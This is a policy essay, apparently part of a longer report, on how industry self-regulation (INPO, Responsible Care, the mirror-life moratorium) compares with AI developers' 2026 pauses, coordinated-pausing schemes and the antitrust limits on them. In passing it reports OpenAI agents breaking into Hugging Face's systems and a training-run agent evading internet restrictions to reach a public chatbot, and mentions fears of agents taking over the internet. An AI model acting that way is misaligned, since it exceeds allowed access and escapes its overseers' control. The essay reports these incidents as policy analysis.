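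This pressure could be slow to work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years and complained to the senior management of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, acted on a tip, found that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's criticism then became much blunter. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, told the company that corporate management was at fault and that the plant was an embarrassment to the whole industry. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the plant stayed closed until 1989.

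The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that INPO needed the shutdown. Executives had tolerated bad ratings for years, but they could not tolerate a closed plant that was losing money every day. Rees likewise argues that INPO's authority depended on the NRC's backing. A utility that ignored its peers knew that the NRC might fine it or close it.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and there was no group of American plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO and the NRC have also both missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

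Plant staff are probably franker with inspectors who will not publish what they hear, but the secrecy also prevents people who live next to a plant from finding out how it scored. A campaign group sued the NRC for a set of INPO's incident reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them.

INPO's success depended partly on the fact that most of its members were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could lend its best engineers to one in Georgia without losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff.

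### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business. In 1988 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada. Companies promised to follow its principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution, running processes safely and transporting chemicals. They reported their own progress to the association. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association expelled no company for falling short.

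In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took each facility's toxic releases from a federal inventory, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business. Members did not improve faster than other firms on this measure, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly.

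King and Lenox attribute the result to free riding. All members shared whatever good reputation the programme earned, including those that spent nothing on it. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from membership and, since nobody checked, no reason to stay away.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) also found that members' plants released more pollution than comparable plants, by about 16 per cent after weighting for toxicity. But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, companies will do more by themselves to prevent an AI accident that would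 ruin them than one that would harm everyone else. The largest catastrophes are partly of the second kind, because a company can't lose more than it has, however much harm it does to others.

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, tightened the programme in the 2000s. Members must now get an outside auditor to certify their management systems, and the council publishes safety and environmental figures for each company. This makes it harder to join and do nothing. But the auditors mainly check that a company has procedures and follows them, which it can do while still polluting heavily.

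### Mirror life: stopping before there is a product

Both industries acted after people had died or nearly died, with expensive plants already running. Biologists working on mirror life stopped much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

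In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in the journal *Science*, that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to infect it. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody would be able to remove it once it had spread. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, including the lead author, Kate Adamala, who gave up her work on them.

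Stopping work on mirror bacteria was easier because it meant giving up little. No company had a mirror bacterium to sell, few laboratories had the skills to make one, and anyone who carried on regardless would have needed years of work to gain very little. Chemists could also keep making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes do not easily break them down.

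Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Some would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, because it would remove one of the main obstacles to a whole mirror cell. Others consider it a valuable tool for making drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on mirror cells in 2025. But in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that governments still had no coordinated plan, so restraint depended on promises from researchers and funders. Those promises may be enough while the work is difficult and unprofitable, but they will be less reassuring if mirror ribosomes become ordinary laboratory equipment.

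Frontier AI developers already have products, investors and rivals, and any agreement between them has to hold even when they are tempted to cheat.

### What AI developers tell each other

The industry's main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as outsiders' attempts to misuse them; and capabilities that could endanger the public. The focus is on weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member at the time.

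This exchange resembles INPO's sharing of fault reports, such as news of a stuck valve, but not the inspections, the ratings or the insurance. The three kinds of information also differ in how much a company gives up by sharing them. A company that warns a rival about a trick that defeats safeguards gives up little and helps everyone repair the fault. A company that reports an unexpected capability in an unreleased model also tells its competitors what they could soon build. Outsiders cannot see how much the members share about such capabilities, because the exchange is confidential.

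### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers act on such news together. Testers would examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and any similar models. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too. The failed model's developer would then secure it, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume only once the model had passed a safety threshold, which might have to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

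The scheme makes developers hostages of each other in Rees's sense. If one of five companies trains a dangerous model, the other four lose money too, so each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety work and to share its own. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions that differ mainly in who holds power.

| Version | Who tests the model | Who alerts the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who ends it |
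|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or an outsider | The developer, by publishing the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
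| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In the voluntary version, a developer publishes its test results before releasing a model, which gives outside researchers time to object. The developer decides whether the objections justify stopping, and it can choose tests that its model is likely to pass. This was close to existing practice in 2023, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three versions.

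Under a pausing agreement, the auditor finds the danger, but the developer has to report it to its competitors. The contract sets a penalty for continuing development, and independent arbitrators settle disputes. A rich company could pay the penalty and continue, because courts in many countries rarely force a party to do what it promised. Rivals also have to find out about a breach before they can enforce the contract. Alaga and Schuett suggest a variation in which the Frontier Model Forum could require its members to report failures and pause. The agreement the forum announced in 2025 covers sharing information but doesn't require members to pause.

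A mutual auditor would most resemble INPO. It would test every developer's models to the same standard, tell all the developers when a model fails, and decide when they may start again. Its access to the models would let it see at least part of what the developers are doing. Alaga and Schuett find this version especially promising, but companies would be risking very large sums on one organisation's judgement, and would probably agree only if their main competitors did. Companies might sign more readily if each could choose its own auditor, but one that had fallen behind might then welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. The leading company could also abuse a pause, by raising a false alarm to hold back its competitors.

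The auditor has no real punishment of its own, whereas INPO had the insurer and, behind it, the NRC. Alaga and Schuett mention that cloud companies could fill this gap by writing the pause into their terms of service and cutting off computing power to a developer that ignores it. This would not threaten a developer with its own data centres.

When the law requires pausing, the regulator can investigate, fine companies and decide when work resumes. This is the only version in which someone answerable to voters takes part in the decision. But it is slow to create, companies can lobby to weaken it, and a government may prefer a regulator that never uses its powers.

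All four versions leave the hardest definitions open: how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and how alike two models must be for both to stop. Researchers may also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, which could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the supposed benefits are only plausible, because nobody had tried the scheme. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing did not commit the experts to anything.

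### The calls and pauses of 2026

When dangerous results arrived, only voluntary restraint was available. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model, Astra, and that it was slowing the model down. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave Astra as one reason for stronger safeguards. The other was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios reported a two-week pause in some of the company's training.

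In July, employees from across the industry asked for help in pacing AI development. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that early in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs might have to slow down because AI was doing more of the research and becoming harder to monitor. On 12 September the heads of the companies joined in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to itself. Utilities had reacted to Three Mile Island in much the same way.

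Dario Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. By that evening, Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their calls would otherwise look like a bid for regulatory capture.

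Four rivals had just said publicly that they wanted to slow down, which could build some of the trust that the assurance version of the racing game requires. But a company planning to cheat would have said the same thing. Nobody had defined "slow", named a date or proposed a penalty for breaking the promise.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed obstacles including competition, profits and opposition from President Trump. Some joint limits also carried a legal risk, though Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued more fundamentally that Anthropic should not set the pace, even if Amodei was sincere, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

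OpenAI soon had to pause again, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services ran as normal, and the company did not rule out further pauses, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives 1 October as the pause's end date.

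In Alaga and Schuett's terms, OpenAI tested its own models, triggered its own pauses, enforced them and decided when to end them. It paused because of an incident on its own computers, which is a strong reason, and it told the public. No arrangement obliged other developers to pause at the same time, though similar models elsewhere might have had the same fault.

The companies also had no regulator like the NRC behind them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the president's terms for the industry at a White House meeting on 29 September as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A White House accord did encourage companies to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for more, arguing that pacing needs both collective action by the labs and government measures that change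 incentives and make monitoring easier.

### What one company's delay is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic was prepared to extend it. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

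A company that stops work alone can delay the world's first dangerous model by no more than its lead over its nearest rival, and a company in second place cannot delay it. Suppose the leader would build such a model in week 50 and its nearest rival would do so in week 58. If the leader stops all its work for six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives in week 56, six weeks later than it would have. If the leader stops for half a year, the rival builds one first, in week 58, so the delay is only eight weeks. If both companies stop for half a year, and no third is close behind, the delay is the full half year. All of this assumes that the rival keeps its old pace and was not relying on copying the leader.

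The actual gain was probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or a third to half of a day for each week of delay. Anthropic held back one training run but continued its other research, which also brings dangerous capabilities closer. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect, but the true effect would have to be several times larger than their estimate to amount to weeks.

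They expect the shorter waiting period to have more effect. If the 14-day rule applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Still, a short wait that slows research for every new model appears to delay progress more than a long delay to one training run. Developers negotiating a joint pause should therefore argue at least as hard about which activities stop as about how long they stop.

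A company that acts alone seems to give up a lot for little benefit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic gave up a large part of that margin and gained the world two or three days.

Its defenders can reply that time was not the main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the weights harder to steal and the model better behaved, the model will be safer whenever it arrives. The forecasters' figure does not measure this improvement. Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before anyone has to rely on one.

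Amodei's own defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. He believes this works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, and admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to make this worthwhile.

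Others defend Anthropic for slowing down without stopping. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but every company in the race can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them stops.

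So the case for acting alone depends mostly on whether others follow. In one encouraging case, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators in September, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks, so this is little evidence of whether a rival would match a delay. Rivals would also have to believe that the delay was real. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake delay. Anthropic's competitors have to guess which of them is right unless somebody can see what its computers are doing between November and January.

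## Keeping agreements between rivals within competition law

Companies would rely less on guesswork about each other's pauses if they exchanged plans and signed a contract. But a judge could see a contract for a safety pause as much like a cartel agreement, in which companies hold back their products, usually to raise prices. Competition law exists largely to stop cartels.

### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

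Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model does not break it. Neither do two companies that each slow down after watching the other, provided they have reached no understanding. But an understanding can count as an agreement even if it is unwritten or made in public.

Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning they don't ask why the companies made them or whether the agreements did any good. They normally treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output this way. Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff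 can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the case.

People who overpaid because of an illegal agreement can claim three times their loss. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for an AI subscription, and a jury finds that an illegal pause made a year's subscription worth 10 per cent less. The loss would be $480 million and the award $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, which then has no right to make the others contribute. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and the individuals responsible can face up to ten years in prison.

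Developers would answer that they paused to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous.

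The ruling still leaves some room for safety agreements. Companies can argue that a rule makes competition work better. A common safety test, for example, might let customers compare products that they cannot judge for themselves. This is harder to argue for a pause, which works by reducing competition and mostly benefits people who are not party to any sale. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that argument.

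### From sharing a fault to delaying a model

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways AI developers could work together on safety. Sharing incident reports is among the least likely to breach competition law. If OpenAI explains how one of its agents escaped from a test environment, Google can check its own systems without learning anything about OpenAI's prices or launch dates. Exchanging methods for making models behave well carries little legal risk for the same reason.

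Joint testing is also fairly safe when the models are already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason for this limit. Testing an unreleased model would be more useful for preventing a catastrophe, but it would also show a competitor what its rival plans to release and roughly when. An independent tester could reduce this risk by passing on any dangerous findings and keeping the rest confidential.

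Common standards carry a moderate risk under competition law, because large companies can write a standard that small ones cannot afford to meet. The risk is greatest when competitors agree to delay a model. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Felstead sees little legal danger in the voluntary version, in which each developer decides for itself. A direct agreement to pause could be illegal per se. He considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend, but the developers would still be restraining each other, since one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

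A court can find that rivals colluded even if each of them only signed a separate contract with a third party. When Apple opened its e-book shop in 2010, it signed separate contracts with five publishers, and a federal appeals court later held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among them. Each publisher had signed knowing that the others were signing too. Developers would also want to know that their rivals were signing before they agreed to pause, because none of them wants to stop alone.

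In the racing game, companies hold back when cheating is likely to be detected and heavily penalised. A contract to pause can provide for both, with inspections, a duty to notify the other companies and a penalty for breaking the pause. But those clauses are also the best evidence a plaintiff could have that the companies made an agreement and meant to enforce it. A vague promise is safer in court, but it gives the other companies less reason to stop.

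### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows exceptions. The companies must prove that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. Even an agreement to stop selling a product can qualify. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to give up their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to society from less pollution as well as buyers' savings on electricity.

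The Commission's 2023 guidelines let companies count benefits to society when the beneficiaries largely overlap with the buyers of the product. A pause that prevented a global catastrophe would easily meet that condition, since the buyers would be among those saved, but proving that the pause had prevented one would be much harder. The Commission also wrote the guidelines with environmental and social goals in mind, and no developer has tested them on AI.

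European law does not permit every agreement to go slowly, however. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although the companies had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. Plaintiffs in Europe generally cannot claim triple damages, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's approval also gives no protection in an American court, and most of the leading developers are American.

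### The available routes

American law already gives companies several ways to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. His argument is more convincing for tests and incident reports than for a pause.

| Route | What it protects | Help with an agreed pause |
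|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting body | Open, balanced work on technical standards usually gets the rule of reason | Little, if the standard itself delays releases |
| Business review letter | Shows whether the Justice Department intends to sue | Some, but states and customers can still sue |
| Research-cooperation statute | Guarantees the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss | None, because it excludes limits on output |
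| Defense Production Act agreement | Gives a defence against federal, state and private antitrust suits | Possibly a lot, if the government sponsors it |
| New exemption | Whatever Congress chooses | Potentially full |

A standard-setting body could define how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what counts as failing. Each developer would then decide for itself what to do about a failure, while customers and insurers could refuse to deal with developers that ignored it. The process for setting the standard has to be fair. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people they had recruited to vote against plastic conduit, a cheaper rival. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the steel makers' conduct.

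Before starting a joint project, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The department handled some requests within about a week during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the procedure can be quick when officials want it to be. The letter covers only conduct that has not yet begun, and the department can change its mind. The letter also does not prevent a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing.

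The research-cooperation statute is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can limit any later damages to the actual loss. In the example of the 20 million subscribers, damages would be $480 million instead of $1.44 billion. Felstead points out that the statute suits testing and exchanging research but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress could amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

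Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection available today. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors that help with national defence, a term that includes preparing for emergencies and protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Federal officials sponsor the agreement, chair the meetings and keep a record. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers plan together for the pandemic.

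That agreement was meant to get more masks and medicines to hospitals, whereas a pause would hold a product back. Lawyers could argue that preventing AI agents from attacking power stations is as much national defence as supplying masks, but nobody has tried this argument in court. The route also requires an administration willing to sponsor the agreement.

Congress could remove more of the uncertainty by writing a new exemption. Felstead proposes the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model. It lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and it may already cover some information about dangerous models. Companies can't assume such protection will last, since Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

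A law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Competitors may also campaign together for such a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies hope to gain from the result.

### The lawsuit against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the country. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that *Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim under the Sherman Act and seeks triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

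The plaintiffs rely on what the companies' leaders posted in public, rather than the secret emails or meetings that antitrust plaintiffs usually look for. They allege that Amodei's essay was an offer, and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted it by endorsing it the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the pressure not to slow down alone, and a working group that they say has met regularly since then.

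Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without waiting as proof of intent. This gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their legal doubts, even though regulators would benefit from hearing them.

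The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay for a steady supply of better models as well as for today's model. They argue that if the companies slow down together and keep charging the same price, subscribers get less for their money, a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, because models take months to develop.

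That concession probably weakens the claim for damages. Whether there was an agreement is also open to dispute. Four executives can all say that the industry should slow down without promising each other anything, and none of them had said by how much or until when. If the working group discussed only how to test models or report incidents, that would be one of the safer forms of cooperation, but the case would become much more serious if its members discussed when to train or release models. The companies will have to hand over documents about those meetings if a judge lets the case go ahead.

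By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. No court had certified the class or ruled on the claims. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety. Rowley and Amodei seem to agree about the danger but disagree about who should be allowed to set the pace of AI development.

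### The dispute over an exemption

The companies' request had some support in Congress before the lawsuit. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September, Congress had not enacted one.

The Trump administration was unsympathetic. In September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies were asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. By October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called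 this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their position from competitors.

Critics of corporate power were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They have a good case. A leading developer that agrees a common speed with its rivals keeps its lead with less effort. The companies could spend less on training while charging the same subscription. They could also write the safety rules so that a new competitor needed years of paperwork to catch up. Executives can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the remedy that suits their shareholders.

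The critics have some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls for more than 15 years. Each company had promised to share its inventions with the others, so none could gain by being first. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An exemption for AI developers could do similar damage if it let them agree on how much to spend on safety, since competition is one reason companies try to be safer than their rivals.

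Supporters of an exemption can answer that competition also makes developers rush. A company that pauses alone delays development by only a few days and may lose its customers. Companies that want to pause together will consult their lawyers, who will warn them about triple damages. Even if a court eventually approved the pause, the ruling could come years after the model it was meant to delay. Guidance from the federal agencies would not remove the legal risk, because it doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. If Congress will not require a pause, an agreement between companies may be the only way to get one.

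In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements needed special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Two suggested business review letters. One of them asked for "prompt (!)" replies and also warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. The Chamber chose the experts, who were anonymous, so their views may not represent the profession. Their reluctance to give businesses an exemption is still notable because a business lobby selected them.

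One expert raised the more basic objection that regulators lack the expertise, and perhaps the legal power, to balance lost competition against safety. The *Professional Engineers* ruling supports this view. It suggests that guidance can help a lot with joint testing, which the rule of reason already covers, but much less with a pause, because a letter from the Justice Department cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

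In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had stood since 2000, without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

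Congress could discourage companies from using safety as a pretext for collusion by attaching conditions to any exemption. The exemption could cover only a pause triggered by a failed outside test, and expire after a few months unless a regulator renewed it. Congress could also ban any discussion of prices, open the talks to smaller developers and require publication of the record. A company mainly worried about catastrophe would lose little by accepting these terms. The broad exemption that Law360 describes is much harder to defend, as is any version that lets the companies decide when the danger has passed.

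### What legal threats did to the net-zero alliances

Insurers and banks had already seen that a legal threat can affect a joint promise, even without a court judgment. Eight large insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021 with UN support, promising to cut the greenhouse-gas emissions linked to their policies to net zero by 2050. By early 2023 the alliance had about 30 members and had published a method for setting interim targets.

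Munich Re left on 31 March 2023, saying that working collectively exposed it to "material antitrust risks". Zurich left a few days later, but said it wanted to concentrate on helping its customers. On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, suggesting the alliance might be breaking antitrust law and demanding documents. AXA, which had chaired the alliance, left within two weeks, as did Allianz, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London. Fewer than half the members remained that summer. The alliance stopped requiring targets, and in April 2024 the UN replaced it with a discussion forum.

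Banks stayed in their alliance for longer. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 members and grew to more than 140. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership. All six stayed for more than two more years, then left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025. Canada's largest banks followed in January, and several Japanese banks left in the spring. The remaining members loosened the alliance's climate targets in April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in July and August. In October 2025, the members voted to close the alliance, which still had more than 100 members.

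Legal fear explains the insurers' departures fairly well. Munich Re gave it as the reason for leaving before the attorneys general sent their letter, and the largest group of departures came straight after the letter. It explains the American banks' departures less well, because they had stayed in the alliance despite an antitrust investigation that began in 2022. The more obvious change was Donald Trump's election in November 2024, but three weeks later Texas and ten other states also sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies and their membership of climate groups to reduce coal production. The two events were too close together for the dates to show which mattered more. There was also some commercial pressure, as Texas officials had been reviewing whether banks in the alliance could keep the state's bond business.

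The later departures look more like lost interest. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. This is how cooperation breaks down in an assurance game, as each exit gives the remaining members less reason to stay. Some banks may never have been very committed. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to polluting sectors more than other banks had.

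No court ruled that either alliance was illegal, and the banks' alliance had let each member set its own targets. An agreement to delay AI models would be easier to challenge, because it would limit output directly. State attorneys general who disagree with Washington could also sue its members, even if the Justice Department had sent them a favourable letter. Among existing routes, only an agreement under the Defense Production Act would give them a defence against such a suit, and an administration that accuses them of shielding themselves from competition is unlikely to sponsor one.

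## Writing company commitments that can be tested

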